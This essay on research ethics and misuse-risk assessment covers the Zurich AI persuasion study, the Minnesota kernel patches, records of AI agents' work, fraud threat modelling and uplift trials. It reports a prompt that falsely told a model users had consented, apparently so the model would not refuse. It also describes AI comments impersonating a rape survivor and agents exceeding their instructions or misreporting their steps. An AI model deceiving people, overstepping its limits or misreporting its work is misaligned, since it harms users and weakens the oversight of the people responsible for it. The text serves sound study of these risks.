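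The team had published its prompts. In one, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the team falsely told the profiling model that users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". It also told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy, so the false claim was probably meant to keep the model from refusing.

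Hurst thought posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted she might not have foreseen it as a committee member. She would have required the moderators' permission, which they say they would have refused. The moderators also disputed that the deception was necessary, pointing out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its users.

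Later experiments also weaken the argument from necessity. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants consented to take part but did not learn whether their partner was a person or an AI. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) agreed at the start that they might be exposed to persuasive information, and the researchers received instant alerts about unsafe exchanges. People in both studies knew they were taking part in research, so neither study fully reproduces an ordinary forum. Still, both show that researchers can ask for consent first and then conceal a good deal.

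The ethics commission told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The commission could not prevent publication, and the university considered suppression disproportionate because, in its view, the study gave important insights at minimal risk. After the public outcry, the researchers made a fuller apology, decided not to publish and stopped using the data. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university opened an investigation and said its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

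*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the released comments, argues that individual consent can miss harm to a community's shared norms. Even members of r/ChangeMyView who never received an AI reply may now doubt that they are arguing with people. The analysis suggests consulting communities and prohibiting impersonation in forums for debate. If moderators had a veto, they could block research that might embarrass them. The case for a veto is much stronger when researchers pose as members than when they only read members' posts.

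### The Minnesota patches

The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on much of the world's computing equipment. Anyone can propose a change to its code, called a patch, and its maintainers decide whether to accept it. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted patches that appeared to fix small faults but would have introduced security weaknesses. They wanted to find out whether an attacker could get such changes, which they called "hypocrite commits", into open-source software.

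In public statements, the researchers said they had warned maintainers as soon as one approved a flawed patch, before it could enter the code. They said they were studying the patching process rather than the people, and that asking permission would have put maintainers on the lookout. In April 2021, after the same research group sent further patches that maintainers distrusted, the senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman stopped accepting contributions from the university. Maintainers then spent time rechecking the university's earlier patches. The researchers apologised in an open letter for experimenting on the community without its permission. They withdrew their paper, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, had already accepted.

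According to Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, the researchers had not realised that they were enrolling people in an experiment, and did not get an ethics board's approval. During peer review they were advised to contact their board, which ruled that the work was not human-subjects research. The ruling settled only the study's category, leaving open whether the researchers could deceive maintainers and use their unpaid time, and what would happen to Linux users if a warning came too late. The Common Rule's instruction to ignore long-range effects leaves a similar gap.

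The Zurich committee gave relevant advice before the experiment, and the researchers did not follow it. The Minnesota board cleared its researchers afterwards, on a point that had little to do with the maintainers' complaint. No one who could speak for the affected community agreed to either study.

The Minnesota researchers might have avoided this by asking a few of the project's leaders to authorise an unannounced test. Companies do something similar when they send simulated phishing emails to their own staff. The people being tested do not know when it will happen, but someone with authority over the system has set limits and can stop it.

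### What papers report

The Linux case helped change how security conferences handle ethics. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Dralle, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 calls for papers and 37 review forms from the four leading security and privacy conferences, and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. Nine interviewees mentioned the Linux paper when explaining why concern with ethics had grown, though one senior researcher thought it was only a catalyst.

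Two of the conferences set up research ethics committees in 2022, and a third has since done the same. When a reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and ask the authors questions. The committee then makes a recommendation to the conference's chairs, who decide. Authors can therefore discuss their work with people who have technical knowledge, which many university boards lack, but only after the experiment is over. Some interviewees warned that too many rules would encourage box-ticking, with authors asking a language model to write their ethics sections.

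Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the same four conferences published in 2024 and found no discussion of ethics in 839 (73%). Most of those 839 presented theory, proofs, system designs or methods for finding vulnerabilities, so many may have had little to report about participants. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics and all but 17 mentioned a review board's approval, but only 64 mentioned informed consent. Two researchers independently coded each of the first 460 papers, and a single researcher coded each of the rest, with spot checks on a tenth of the sample.

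The same team interviewed 24 security researchers, some of whom had also served as reviewers or on ethics committees. They wanted research to be ethical but disagreed about which values mattered and how to decide. Many described ethics as weighing harm against benefit, and one said it might be unethical "to not do a little harm" if a lot of good would follow. The Zurich researchers reasoned similarly. The interviewees had volunteered to talk about ethics, so other researchers may well think about it less.

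Reporting is much sparser in data visualisation. Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, checked 255 papers from the 2024 and 2025 editions of IEEE VIS, a major conference in the field.

| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of papers with participants |
|---|---|---|
| Work involving human participants | 189 | 100% |
| Ethics approval and informed consent | 26 | 13.8% |
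| Ethics approval, its number and informed consent | 6 | 3.2% |

The publisher, IEEE, requires authors to name the board that oversaw the work or explain why none did, and to report consent or explain its absence. The figure in the title comes from the 163 papers with participants, 63.9% of the whole sample, that did not report both approval and consent. Besançon and Isenberg stress that a missing statement does not mean the work lacked approval. One person coded each paper, and the authors used ChatGPT to find possible mistakes, which they checked by hand.

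After Besançon criticised other scientists' ethics approvals, publishers and institutions investigated some of his own papers, which lacked the required details. They cleared the work, but he and his co-authors had to reconstruct old rules, some of which existed only in French or had vanished from the web. His earlier investigation with colleagues had shown that an approval number proves little unless readers know which plan it refers to. A single medical research institute had reported the same number in more than 248 papers, which covered different populations and countries.

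### When no author understands the whole paper

The voice-cloning paper might have a speech scientist, a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and a clinician as its authors. None of them could defend every line, and some AI papers have hundreds of authors. NeurIPS makes authors responsible for a paper's entire content. That gives the conference a clear rule, but the rule can't mean that each author can explain everything in the paper.

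The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors offers a more workable version. Each author answers for their own part, should know which colleagues are responsible for the other parts, and agrees to help resolve questions about any of the work. If a patient says she never agreed to the release of her voice recordings, the statistician may not know what her consent form said, but he should know which colleague was responsible for consent and must help resolve the complaint. Many journals also print a list of each author's contributions, often using CRediT, a standard set of 14 roles.

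Such a list identifies who did the work, but not necessarily who checked it. Mistakes can easily arise where two people's tasks meet. For example, a clinician might remove patients' names from a spreadsheet while an engineer leaves them in the audio file names, each believing the other has made the data anonymous. A group can reduce this risk by having a second person check each part of the project and understand it well enough to explain it alone. That person also becomes essential when a doctoral student graduates and can no longer be reached.

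Researchers can answer for their work without immediately publishing everyone's name. The Zurich researchers stayed anonymous, and one told a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats. Their university knew who they were and could investigate them. But outsiders who questioned the team were referred to the university's press office, a poor substitute for an explanation from the people who had designed the study.

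### Work done by AI agents

An AI agent cannot lose its job, degree or reputation, so nobody can hold it accountable in Bovens's sense. NeurIPS bars agents and language models from authorship because authors take responsibility for the work. Authors may use any tools to prepare a paper, but they must ensure that the content is correct and original. They must describe an agent's role in the method if that role was important, original or non-standard, but they need not mention basic help with code.

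This rule governs what readers learn from the paper, so a group could comply with it and still be unable to say why an agent excluded one set of recordings. Gautam, Choi and colleagues observed a similar difficulty on a smaller scale in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026). They asked 15 researchers, 11 of them doctoral students, to think aloud while using AI tools to search the literature and develop ideas. The tools' confident tone made it harder to tell which outputs most needed checking, and participants struggled to establish where information had come from. The ways participants found to compensate often added to their mental effort. The study did not cover agents that run experiments, and researchers using those agents see even fewer of the steps.

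Suppose the engineer in the voice-cloning group tells an agent to find more test recordings, and it downloads strangers' voicemail greetings. The group needs to know whether the instruction allowed this, which files the agent took and whether any reached the model. To find out, it needs a log written automatically by the software that runs the agent, because the agent's own summary may be wrong or leave steps out. Some companies have already reported agents that exceeded their instructions.

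A complete log can run to thousands of steps that nobody will read, so the group should add short notes wherever a choice affects people, data or results. They should record in each note who approved the choice and what that person was checking for. A Zurich researcher reviewed every AI comment before it went online, but the review did not stop the AI from posing as a rape survivor.

### A minimum record for the voice-cloning project

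The four researchers could keep the following in one shared folder, with access limited by role:

- The application to the ethics board, the board's full reply with its date, number and conditions, and a note of whether the board has seen each later change.
- The version of the consent form that each speaker signed, with separate answers on training, sharing and public release, and any withdrawal.
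- The source and licence of every recording, and who altered or removed it.
- For any test on a bank's telephone system, the bank's written permission, the accounts and dates it covers, and the employee who can stop the test.
- For each agent, the model version, instructions, permissions and automatic log, and the name of the person who checked the result.
- The person who answers for each part of the project, and the colleague who can explain it in their absence.
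- A dated note whenever the group changes what it collects, tests or leaves out.

The folder would itself be sensitive, since it links patients' names to their voices. The group should store consent forms apart from the audio, agree with the board how long to keep everything, and prepare a version without names for outsiders such as a journal. The dated notes can be brief. An invented example might read:

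> On 14 March, A.K. removed eleven recordings because a relative who had not signed a consent form was speaking in the background. L.M. listened to all eleven and agreed. They tried cutting out the relative's voice, but too little of the patient's speech remained.

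## Working out how a model could be misused

The voice-cloning group's records can show how it treated its patients, but not how much its model would add to the tools fraudsters already have. The group promised its funder to find that out before releasing anything, and can do so in six steps:

1. Screen the project to see whether it needs a full assessment.
2. Write threat models, which state who might misuse the model, for what, by what steps and with what other resources.
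3. Establish what those people can already do without the model.
4. Estimate the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release would add.
5. List the defences, and who would have to provide them.
6. Decide in advance which result would change the plan.

### Three guides to the procedure

Much of this comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Foundation models are large models that people can adapt to many tasks, and "open" here means that anyone can download the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The paper adapted threat modelling from computer security because researchers kept disagreeing about whether open models were dangerous. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework to seven studies of misuse, they found the risk analysis incomplete in six. The seventh, a 2019 study of voice-cloning scams, dealt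 at least partly with every step. They acknowledge that an incomplete analysis could still reach the right conclusion, but it could not show by itself that open models had increased the risk. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they were not neutral, though one of their two worked cases went against open models.

Other groups soon took up the framework. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, restated its steps a few months later. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a second draft of its own guidelines in January 2025. It put more emphasis on marginal risk and followed comments from more than 70 experts, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use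 Foundation Models* (2025). This draft was still the latest version in March 2026, according to an update to Werner (2024), *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the only one of the three guides tied to a law. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, gives companies a way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The chapter's drafters assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

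| | Kapoor and colleagues | NIST's second draft | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is it for? | Anyone assessing a model with open weights | Mainly the original developers of large general-purpose models | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models in the EU |
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody | Nobody | Companies that sign, though the AI Act's duties also bind those that don't |
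| When does the work start? | Before a decision on open release | Before training | During development, with a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market |
| What is the yardstick? | Existing technology or closed models | Tools that attackers already have | Levels of risk that the company has defined |
| Who decides what is acceptable? | Left open | The developer, under its own risk tolerance | The company, under criteria it must write down and justify |

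The voice-cloning group doesn't have to follow any of this. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters and leaves out smaller, specialised ones, though it notes that people can misuse those too. The group can still use the method, but no one will check whether it has.

### Screening the project

Most projects don't need a full assessment. Companies that follow the EU code run quick tests, often automated, at "trigger points", which they can define by the date, the computing power used so far or the number of people with access. If a test raises concern, the company looks more closely. NIST also recommends starting with tests that need few resources and moving to more demanding ones if the results are worrying or unclear. A simple test that finds nothing is only reassuring if the testers tried hard to get the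 model to perform at its best, as an attacker would.

A university group can usually screen its project by discussing three questions. Could someone use the result to harm people outside the project? Would that harm become easier, cheaper or more common than it is now? How much work would a stranger need to do first? For a purely theoretical paper, one sentence is usually enough to answer all three, but the voice-cloning project clearly needs the full assessment. The group should ask the questions again if the project changes, for example if the model starts to work with five minutes of speech instead of 30.

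### Writing a threat model

A claim such as "criminals might misuse this" is too vague to check. NIST wants developers to name the attacker, the sequence of tasks that leads to harm, how the model's capabilities relate to each task, and the harm itself. One capability can require several threat models, since a criminal gang and a government might use it in different ways. Kapoor and colleagues likewise criticise researchers who treat "cybersecurity risk" as a single threat, because finding software weaknesses and writing malicious programs need separate analyses.

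The voice-cloning group might write one threat model for bank fraud, another for calls to relatives and another for someone who imitates an ex-partner. The first could read as follows:

> Three or four fraudsters want to steal from a bank customer. They choose someone with many hours of speech online, such as a podcaster, and buy the customer's personal details from a stolen database. One of them can program, and spends a few days adapting our model to the customer's voice on a rented computer. They call the bank, type what the voice should say, pass the identity check and order a transfer. They move the money abroad before the customer notices.

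A specific threat model is more useful than a general warning because an outsider can correct it. A bank's fraud investigator might point out that fraudulent callers rarely get as far as the identity check, or that they would copy a voice from a few seconds of speech with another tool instead of the group's model. NIST recommends basing threat models on real data, case studies or expert opinion. The group should write down only as much detail as its readers need, because a very thorough threat model could help a fraudster. NIST accepts that developers may have to restrict who sees sensitive threat models.

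The fraudsters have to complete every step, and the model helps with only one. Each percentage in the table below is the chance of completing a step after completing the earlier ones. These figures and all the project's later ones are invented.

| Step | Chance now | Chance with the group's model | Who could make it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the customer's details | 50% | 50% | Companies that hold the data |
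| Make a convincing copy of the voice | 20% | 30% | The group |
| Pass the bank's checks | 40% | 40% | The bank |
| Move the money in time | 50% | 50% | The bank |
| All four | 2% | 3% | |

Multiplying the four chances gives the last row. Even a perfect copy of the voice would raise the success rate only to 10%, because most attempts would still fail at the other steps. NIST makes the same general point about threats to public safety, which often face physical obstacles, such as equipment and distribution, that a model does not remove.

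### Finding out what existing tools allow

People who want to release something often say that criminals can already cause the same harm with other tools. The environmental team at Stanford argued this about surveillance. The claim may well be true, but it needs evidence, and Kapoor and colleagues reached opposite answers in the two cases they worked through.

Kapoor and colleagues first considered software that finds weaknesses in other software. Attackers had long used automated tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools to find and fix weaknesses. The researchers also knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the task with open models, so they judged the marginal risk low. They then considered fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had made these possible for years, but people could now tune an open model to produce images of a particular person, and once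 someone had shared the tuned model, others needed little skill to use it. The researchers concluded that open models added considerable risk in this case.

Besides checking that other tools exist, the voice-cloning group therefore needs to find out how good they are, what they cost, how much skill they require and how often fraudsters use them. NIST suggests studying "proxy models", similar models already in use, for evidence of actual misuse, which here would mean studying other voice-cloning tools. The group could try a few on recordings of its own members, read the tools' terms of use and ask a bank how many cloned voices it catches.

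The group must also decide what to compare its model with. If it is choosing between a public download and a service it controls, the baseline for the download is the service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the service would be safe. If the group is deciding whether to release the model in any form, the baseline is a world without the model.

### Estimating the added harm

For fraud, the group can put the comparison into a formula:

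> added harm = (A1 × s1 − A0 × s0) × H

A is the number of attempts in a year, s is the share that succeed, and H is the average harm from each success. The 0 stands for before the release and the 1 for after.

Suppose fraudsters now make 200 attempts a year of the kind described in the threat model, and 2% succeed, which makes four successful frauds. After the model's release, they would make 260 attempts and 3% would succeed, which makes 7.8. The release would therefore add 3.8 frauds a year. At $50,000 of harm each, that is $190,000 of added harm a year.

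The group could easily leave out the change in attempts. With attempts fixed at 200, its estimate falls to $100,000, because it has counted existing fraudsters becoming more successful but not new ones joining in. NIST mentions both effects: a model may make malicious activity more effective, and may also make it cheaper or more frequent. The success rate gets more attention, probably because researchers can measure it in an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without the model. Such a trial cannot show how many people would take up fraud because it had become easier. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on these evaluations, opened for comment in November ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI).

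To find out which guess matters most, the group can change one input at a time by a fifth and leave the others alone:

| Input | Estimate if the input is a fifth lower | Estimate if it is a fifth higher |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts after release (260) | $112,000 | $268,000 |
| Success rate after release (3%) | $112,000 | $268,000 |
| Attempts before release (200) | $230,000 | $150,000 |
| Success rate before release (2%) | $230,000 | $150,000 |
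| Harm per success ($50,000) | $152,000 | $228,000 |

The number of attempts after the release and their success rate matter most, and equally, because the formula multiplies them together. The group will know much less about the number of attempts than about the success rate. A trial could narrow down the success rate, and a bank might supply the figures for current fraud, but the number of future attempts has to be guessed. If the group thinks there could be anywhere from 200 to 400 attempts after the release, that uncertainty alone makes the estimate range from $100,000 to $400,000.

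Some errors affect several inputs at once. If the bank notices only half of all attempts, both counts and the estimate should be twice as high, provided the success rates are right. The formula also uses the same H before and after the release. If a better voice let fraudsters steal $60,000 at a time instead of $50,000, the added harm would be $268,000, because the larger sum would apply to all 7.8 frauds, not only the extra ones.

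The group should report a range as well as its best guess. With 200 attempts and a success rate of 2.2% after the release, the model adds only $20,000 a year. With 400 attempts and a success rate of 4%, it adds $600,000. A reader who saw only the best guess of $190,000 would think the group knew far more than it does.

### Adding the defences

The group could build a safeguard into the model, such as an inaudible watermark that banks can detect. If this lowered the success rate after the release from 3% to 2.2%, the added harm would fall to $86,000. The 60 extra attempts would account for $60,000 of that even at today's success rate of 2%. To prevent any added harm, the safeguard would have to lower the success rate to about 1.5%.

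The 2.2% figure assumes the safeguard works. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle and that methods for testing them are immature. Someone with the model's weights may be able to remove a watermark, so the group should have a determined colleague try to remove it before relying on that figure.

Other defences depend on people outside the group. Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general models that can make fake sexual images, because many ran on a phone or laptop, but they thought platforms could still crack down on versions tuned for abuse and on the images themselves. The equivalent for bank fraud might be a rule that staff call customers back on a known number before making a large transfer. NIST also recommends working with others to protect against AI-enabled fraud, and the group could at least warn the banks before it publishes.

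The group can't credit its release with the benefit of a defence that would have helped without the model. Suppose the bank's call-back rule halves the success rate of every fraud, whichever voice tool the caller uses. The rate before the release falls to 1% and the rate after it to 1.5%, so the model adds $95,000. If the group halves only the second rate, the formula gives minus $5,000, and the release wrongly seems to reduce fraud slightly.

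### Fixing the limit in advance

By the time the group has an estimate, it will have spent more than a year on the model and drafted a paper, so almost any number could look acceptable. The group should therefore choose its limit before it runs the tests and give that limit to an outsider.

The EU code goes furthest, requiring a company to describe and justify its criteria for accepting or rejecting a risk, including tiers of increasing risk, and to outline the protections each tier would need. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, the company must then use these criteria to decide whether to proceed with the model. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add protections and assess the model again. NIST recommends that developers record the concrete steps they will take if their protections prove inadequate. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they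 offer no rule for making the decision.

The company still chooses its own criteria under the code, so a lenient company could set lenient ones. A written limit at least lets a regulator or critic see when the company has moved it. For the voice-cloning group, it might look like this:

> We will not make the weights public if our best estimate of the added harm, with safeguards in place, is above $100,000 a year, or if our high estimate is above $250,000. Our colleague at another university received these limits on 3 May, before we began testing. If we change them, we will explain why in the paper.

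With a best estimate of $86,000, the group would narrowly meet its first limit. Just 15 more attempts a year would raise the estimate to $102,500. NIST suggests leaving a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the real one, with a larger margin when the risk is more severe or less certain. Attackers have more time than testers and keep learning after the release. A group this close to its limit should collect better evidence or choose a more restricted release.

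### Where the method is weak

A0 and s0 describe fraud before the release, but the proper comparison is with what would have happened in the same year without the release. If other companies' tools would have raised attempts to 230 and the success rate to 2.5% anyway, the group's model would add $102,500 a year, not $190,000. Published verdicts can also go out of date. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from automated searches for software weaknesses to be low. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Models have improved a great deal since then, so applying that verdict to a current model would require repeating the analysis.

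Estimates are also hard to check afterwards. Even if the group is right to expect 7.8 frauds a year, chance alone would produce four or fewer in about one year in nine, assuming the frauds are independent. An observer in such a year would see no increase. NIST encourages developers to compare past predictions with what happened, where they can, but for rare crimes this could take many years and require records from several banks.

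The formula is almost useless for catastrophes. If a release adds a one in 100,000 chance per year of a $10 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100,000 a year, but if it adds a one in 1,000 chance, the expected harm is $10 million. The group could not run an experiment to find out which probability is right. The EU code appeals to the precautionary principle where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment, and its tiers can be based on what a model can do. In one example from a template by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, once a model can carry out cyberattacks of a given sophistication on its own, the developer treats the risk as unacceptable unless there is adequate protection. A developer can test for that ability without estimating the number of attackers. But somebody still has to set the threshold, and a developer that knows a model has crossed it still doesn't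 know how likely a disaster is. Kapoor and colleagues also admit that their framework can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

Small increases in harm add up. Suppose ten teams release voice models one after another, and each raises the fraudsters' success rate by a tenth of a percentage point. With 200 attempts a year, each team can truthfully report that it added $10,000 of harm. Together they have added $100,000, but each later team used a baseline that earlier teams had already made worse. Similarly, the EU code does not require companies to follow its security measures for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This exemption makes sense for a single company, because a thief could download the better model instead, but one company's open release can then remove a reason for others to protect their models. A conference or funder sees many projects,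 so it can notice the total more easily than any one team. It could ask all the teams to use the same year as their baseline.

Benefits are often missing from these assessments too. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the benefits of open models at length, including for science and competition, but their risk framework has no way to weigh them against the harm or to account for what is lost by not releasing a model. NIST does recommend considering the costs and benefits of safeguards. If 300 patients a year used the cloned voices, an added harm of $190,000 would come to about $630 per patient, or about $290 with the safeguard. Many people would think a patient's own voice is worth more than that. But the patients get the voices while other people lose the money, and a favourable average doesn't compensate those who lose it. The group should therefore report the benefits and harms separately and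 say who receives the benefits and who bears the harms.

### How much a small team should do

NIST accepts that its practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, and the EU code allows smaller companies to give less detail in their reports to the regulator. Four academics can reasonably do less than either would expect of a large laboratory. For the voice-cloning project, two or three days' work should be enough for a first version:

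- a page for each of the two or three most plausible threats
- a conversation with somebody who investigates telephone fraud
- a low, a middle and a high estimate, with the source of each input or the word "guess" beside it
- the limit, its date and the name of the person outside the group who holds it

More work on the estimate is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. If even the high estimate is well below the limit, the group can stop. If even the low estimate is above the limit, the group should change the plan instead of spending money to refine the estimate. The voice-cloning group's estimates range from $20,000 to $600,000, with the limit in between, so better evidence would be worth paying for. A trial is the obvious first step, because the success rate after the release is the only one of the two most important inputs that the group can measure.

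Some small teams shouldn't attempt the estimate alone. As NIST points out, information about chemical and biological weapons may be closely guarded, and developers may lack the expertise to judge such risks. A team whose model designs toxic molecules could easily underestimate the danger, or add to it by researching it. The team should stop after the screening and consult specialists before writing anything down in detail.

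## Testing what a model adds to an attacker's abilities

Tests could replace part of the voice-cloning group's guesswork with evidence. Companies that build large models run similar tests, often to find out whether someone could use a model to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

| Test | What the testers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Give the model a fixed set of questions | How its answers compare with those of experts and other models | Whether a person could act on the answers |
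| Expert red-teaming | Have specialists play the attacker and rate the model's help | Where in a long plan the model helps or fails | Whether other specialists would agree |
| Uplift trial | Assign people at random to work with or without the model | How much the model changes what people achieve | Whether attackers resemble the participants |
| Hostile fine-tuning | Retrain an open-weight model to be as dangerous as possible | How far someone could push the model after its release | What attackers with better methods could do |
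| Safeguard test | Try to get past refusals, filters and monitoring | Whether the protections stop those attempts | New ways around them |

### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the hardest benchmarks in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, designed it around practical problems that virologists meet in the laboratory. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on average in their own specialities. METR (2026) noted that OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of such experts in early 2025. In 2026 Anthropic reported scores more than twice the experts' average, with 55% for Claude Opus 5, 59% for Claude Mythos 5 and 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1.

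Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, argue that a low score on such a test is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but that a high score is ambiguous. Someone who can answer a question about a failed experiment may still be unable to carry out the experiment. Benchmarks also stop being useful once every model does well on them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer gave useful information about new models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks thought to be relevant to real risks, and these are the tasks that still distinguish between models.

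A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the marking is accurate. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which a model tries to design DNA that would get past the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, but Anthropic warns that the automatic marking may reject designs that would work and pass some that wouldn't.

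### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists can challenge a model's answers and follow a plan through many steps. Anthropic had experts develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, a disagreement that an average would hide.

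The reviewers also found figures that were guesses, and errors of a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes. In an earlier round, on Claude Mythos Preview, several experts independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. According to Anthropic, one of them cautioned that people may simply fail to notice errors outside their own field.

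Red-teaming usually has no comparison group. Anthropic asked five biologists, each working with a specialist in language models, to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Every team had the model, so the exercise could not test this belief.

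### How many people a trial needs

In a randomized uplift trial, researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, so that the groups differ only by chance in skill and motivation. Not every study called an uplift trial has this design. Anthropic used the name for an exercise in which all ten participants had Mythos Preview. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify how a study works, what it measures or whether the effect is good or bad.

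The voice-cloning group could run a small trial with listeners. In this invented example, 40 people hear voices from existing tools and another 40 hear voices from the new model. The existing tools fool 12 people (30%) and the new model fools 18 (45%), a gap of 15 percentage points. To see how much of that gap could be chance, the group calculates its standard error:

> √(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 40) ≈ 0.107, or 10.7 points

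The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, so it runs from about −6 to +36 points. A larger trial with the same percentages would give a much narrower interval:

| Listeners per group | 95% interval for the 15-point gap | Chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −6 to +36 | 29% |
| 160 | +5 to +25 | 80% |
| 400 | +8 to +22 | 99% |

The interval for the small trial includes zero, so the group could truthfully write that it found "no statistically significant increase". But a null result from a trial this small is not evidence that the model is safe, because the interval also includes an increase of 36 points, which would more than double the share of people fooled. If the true gap were 15 points, about seven in ten trials of this size would miss it. Even if both groups had been fooled exactly 30% of the time, the interval would have run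 from −20 to +20 points.

To argue that the model is safe, the group should decide in advance on the largest increase it would accept, for example 10 points, and then show that the whole interval lies below it. With 400 listeners in each arm of the trial and 30% fooled in each, the interval would run from about −6 to +6, which meets that standard. The group also needs to test enough voices, because if all 800 people hear copies of the same two speakers, the trial will give a precise estimate only for those two.

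### Novices in a laboratory

The largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory had a similar problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience. Half could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety filters. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

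Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The group with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without. Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that people with the models got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

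The trial was too small to show whether novices are held back by a lack of "tacit knowledge", the skill that comes from doing laboratory work rather than reading about it, though some people took the main result as proof that they are. Its designers overestimated how many participants would complete the core tasks, expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to do so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their forecasts, 12% and 27%, were also too high. Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Hong and colleagues report these figures themselves and call the trial underpowered.

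A reanalysis suggests that bad advice explains some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and a suitable method for joining them before doing any practical work. Sixty people with access to the models requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for several pieces, some of them wrong, and only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded.

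Those who chose wrongly might have failed at the practical stage anyway, so 41% is an upper estimate. Still, the finding weakens the argument that practical skill was the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, so a new trial with current models might show a larger effect. Other SecureBio scientists doubt that inexperience offers much protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

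### Trials at a desk

Models made a much bigger difference when novices only had to answer questions or write code. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of biology tasks, with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Ten participants, from subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between the two conditions. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and did programming tasks in one condition each. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with the models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give is for an odds ratio. The percentages differ by a factor of about three and a half.

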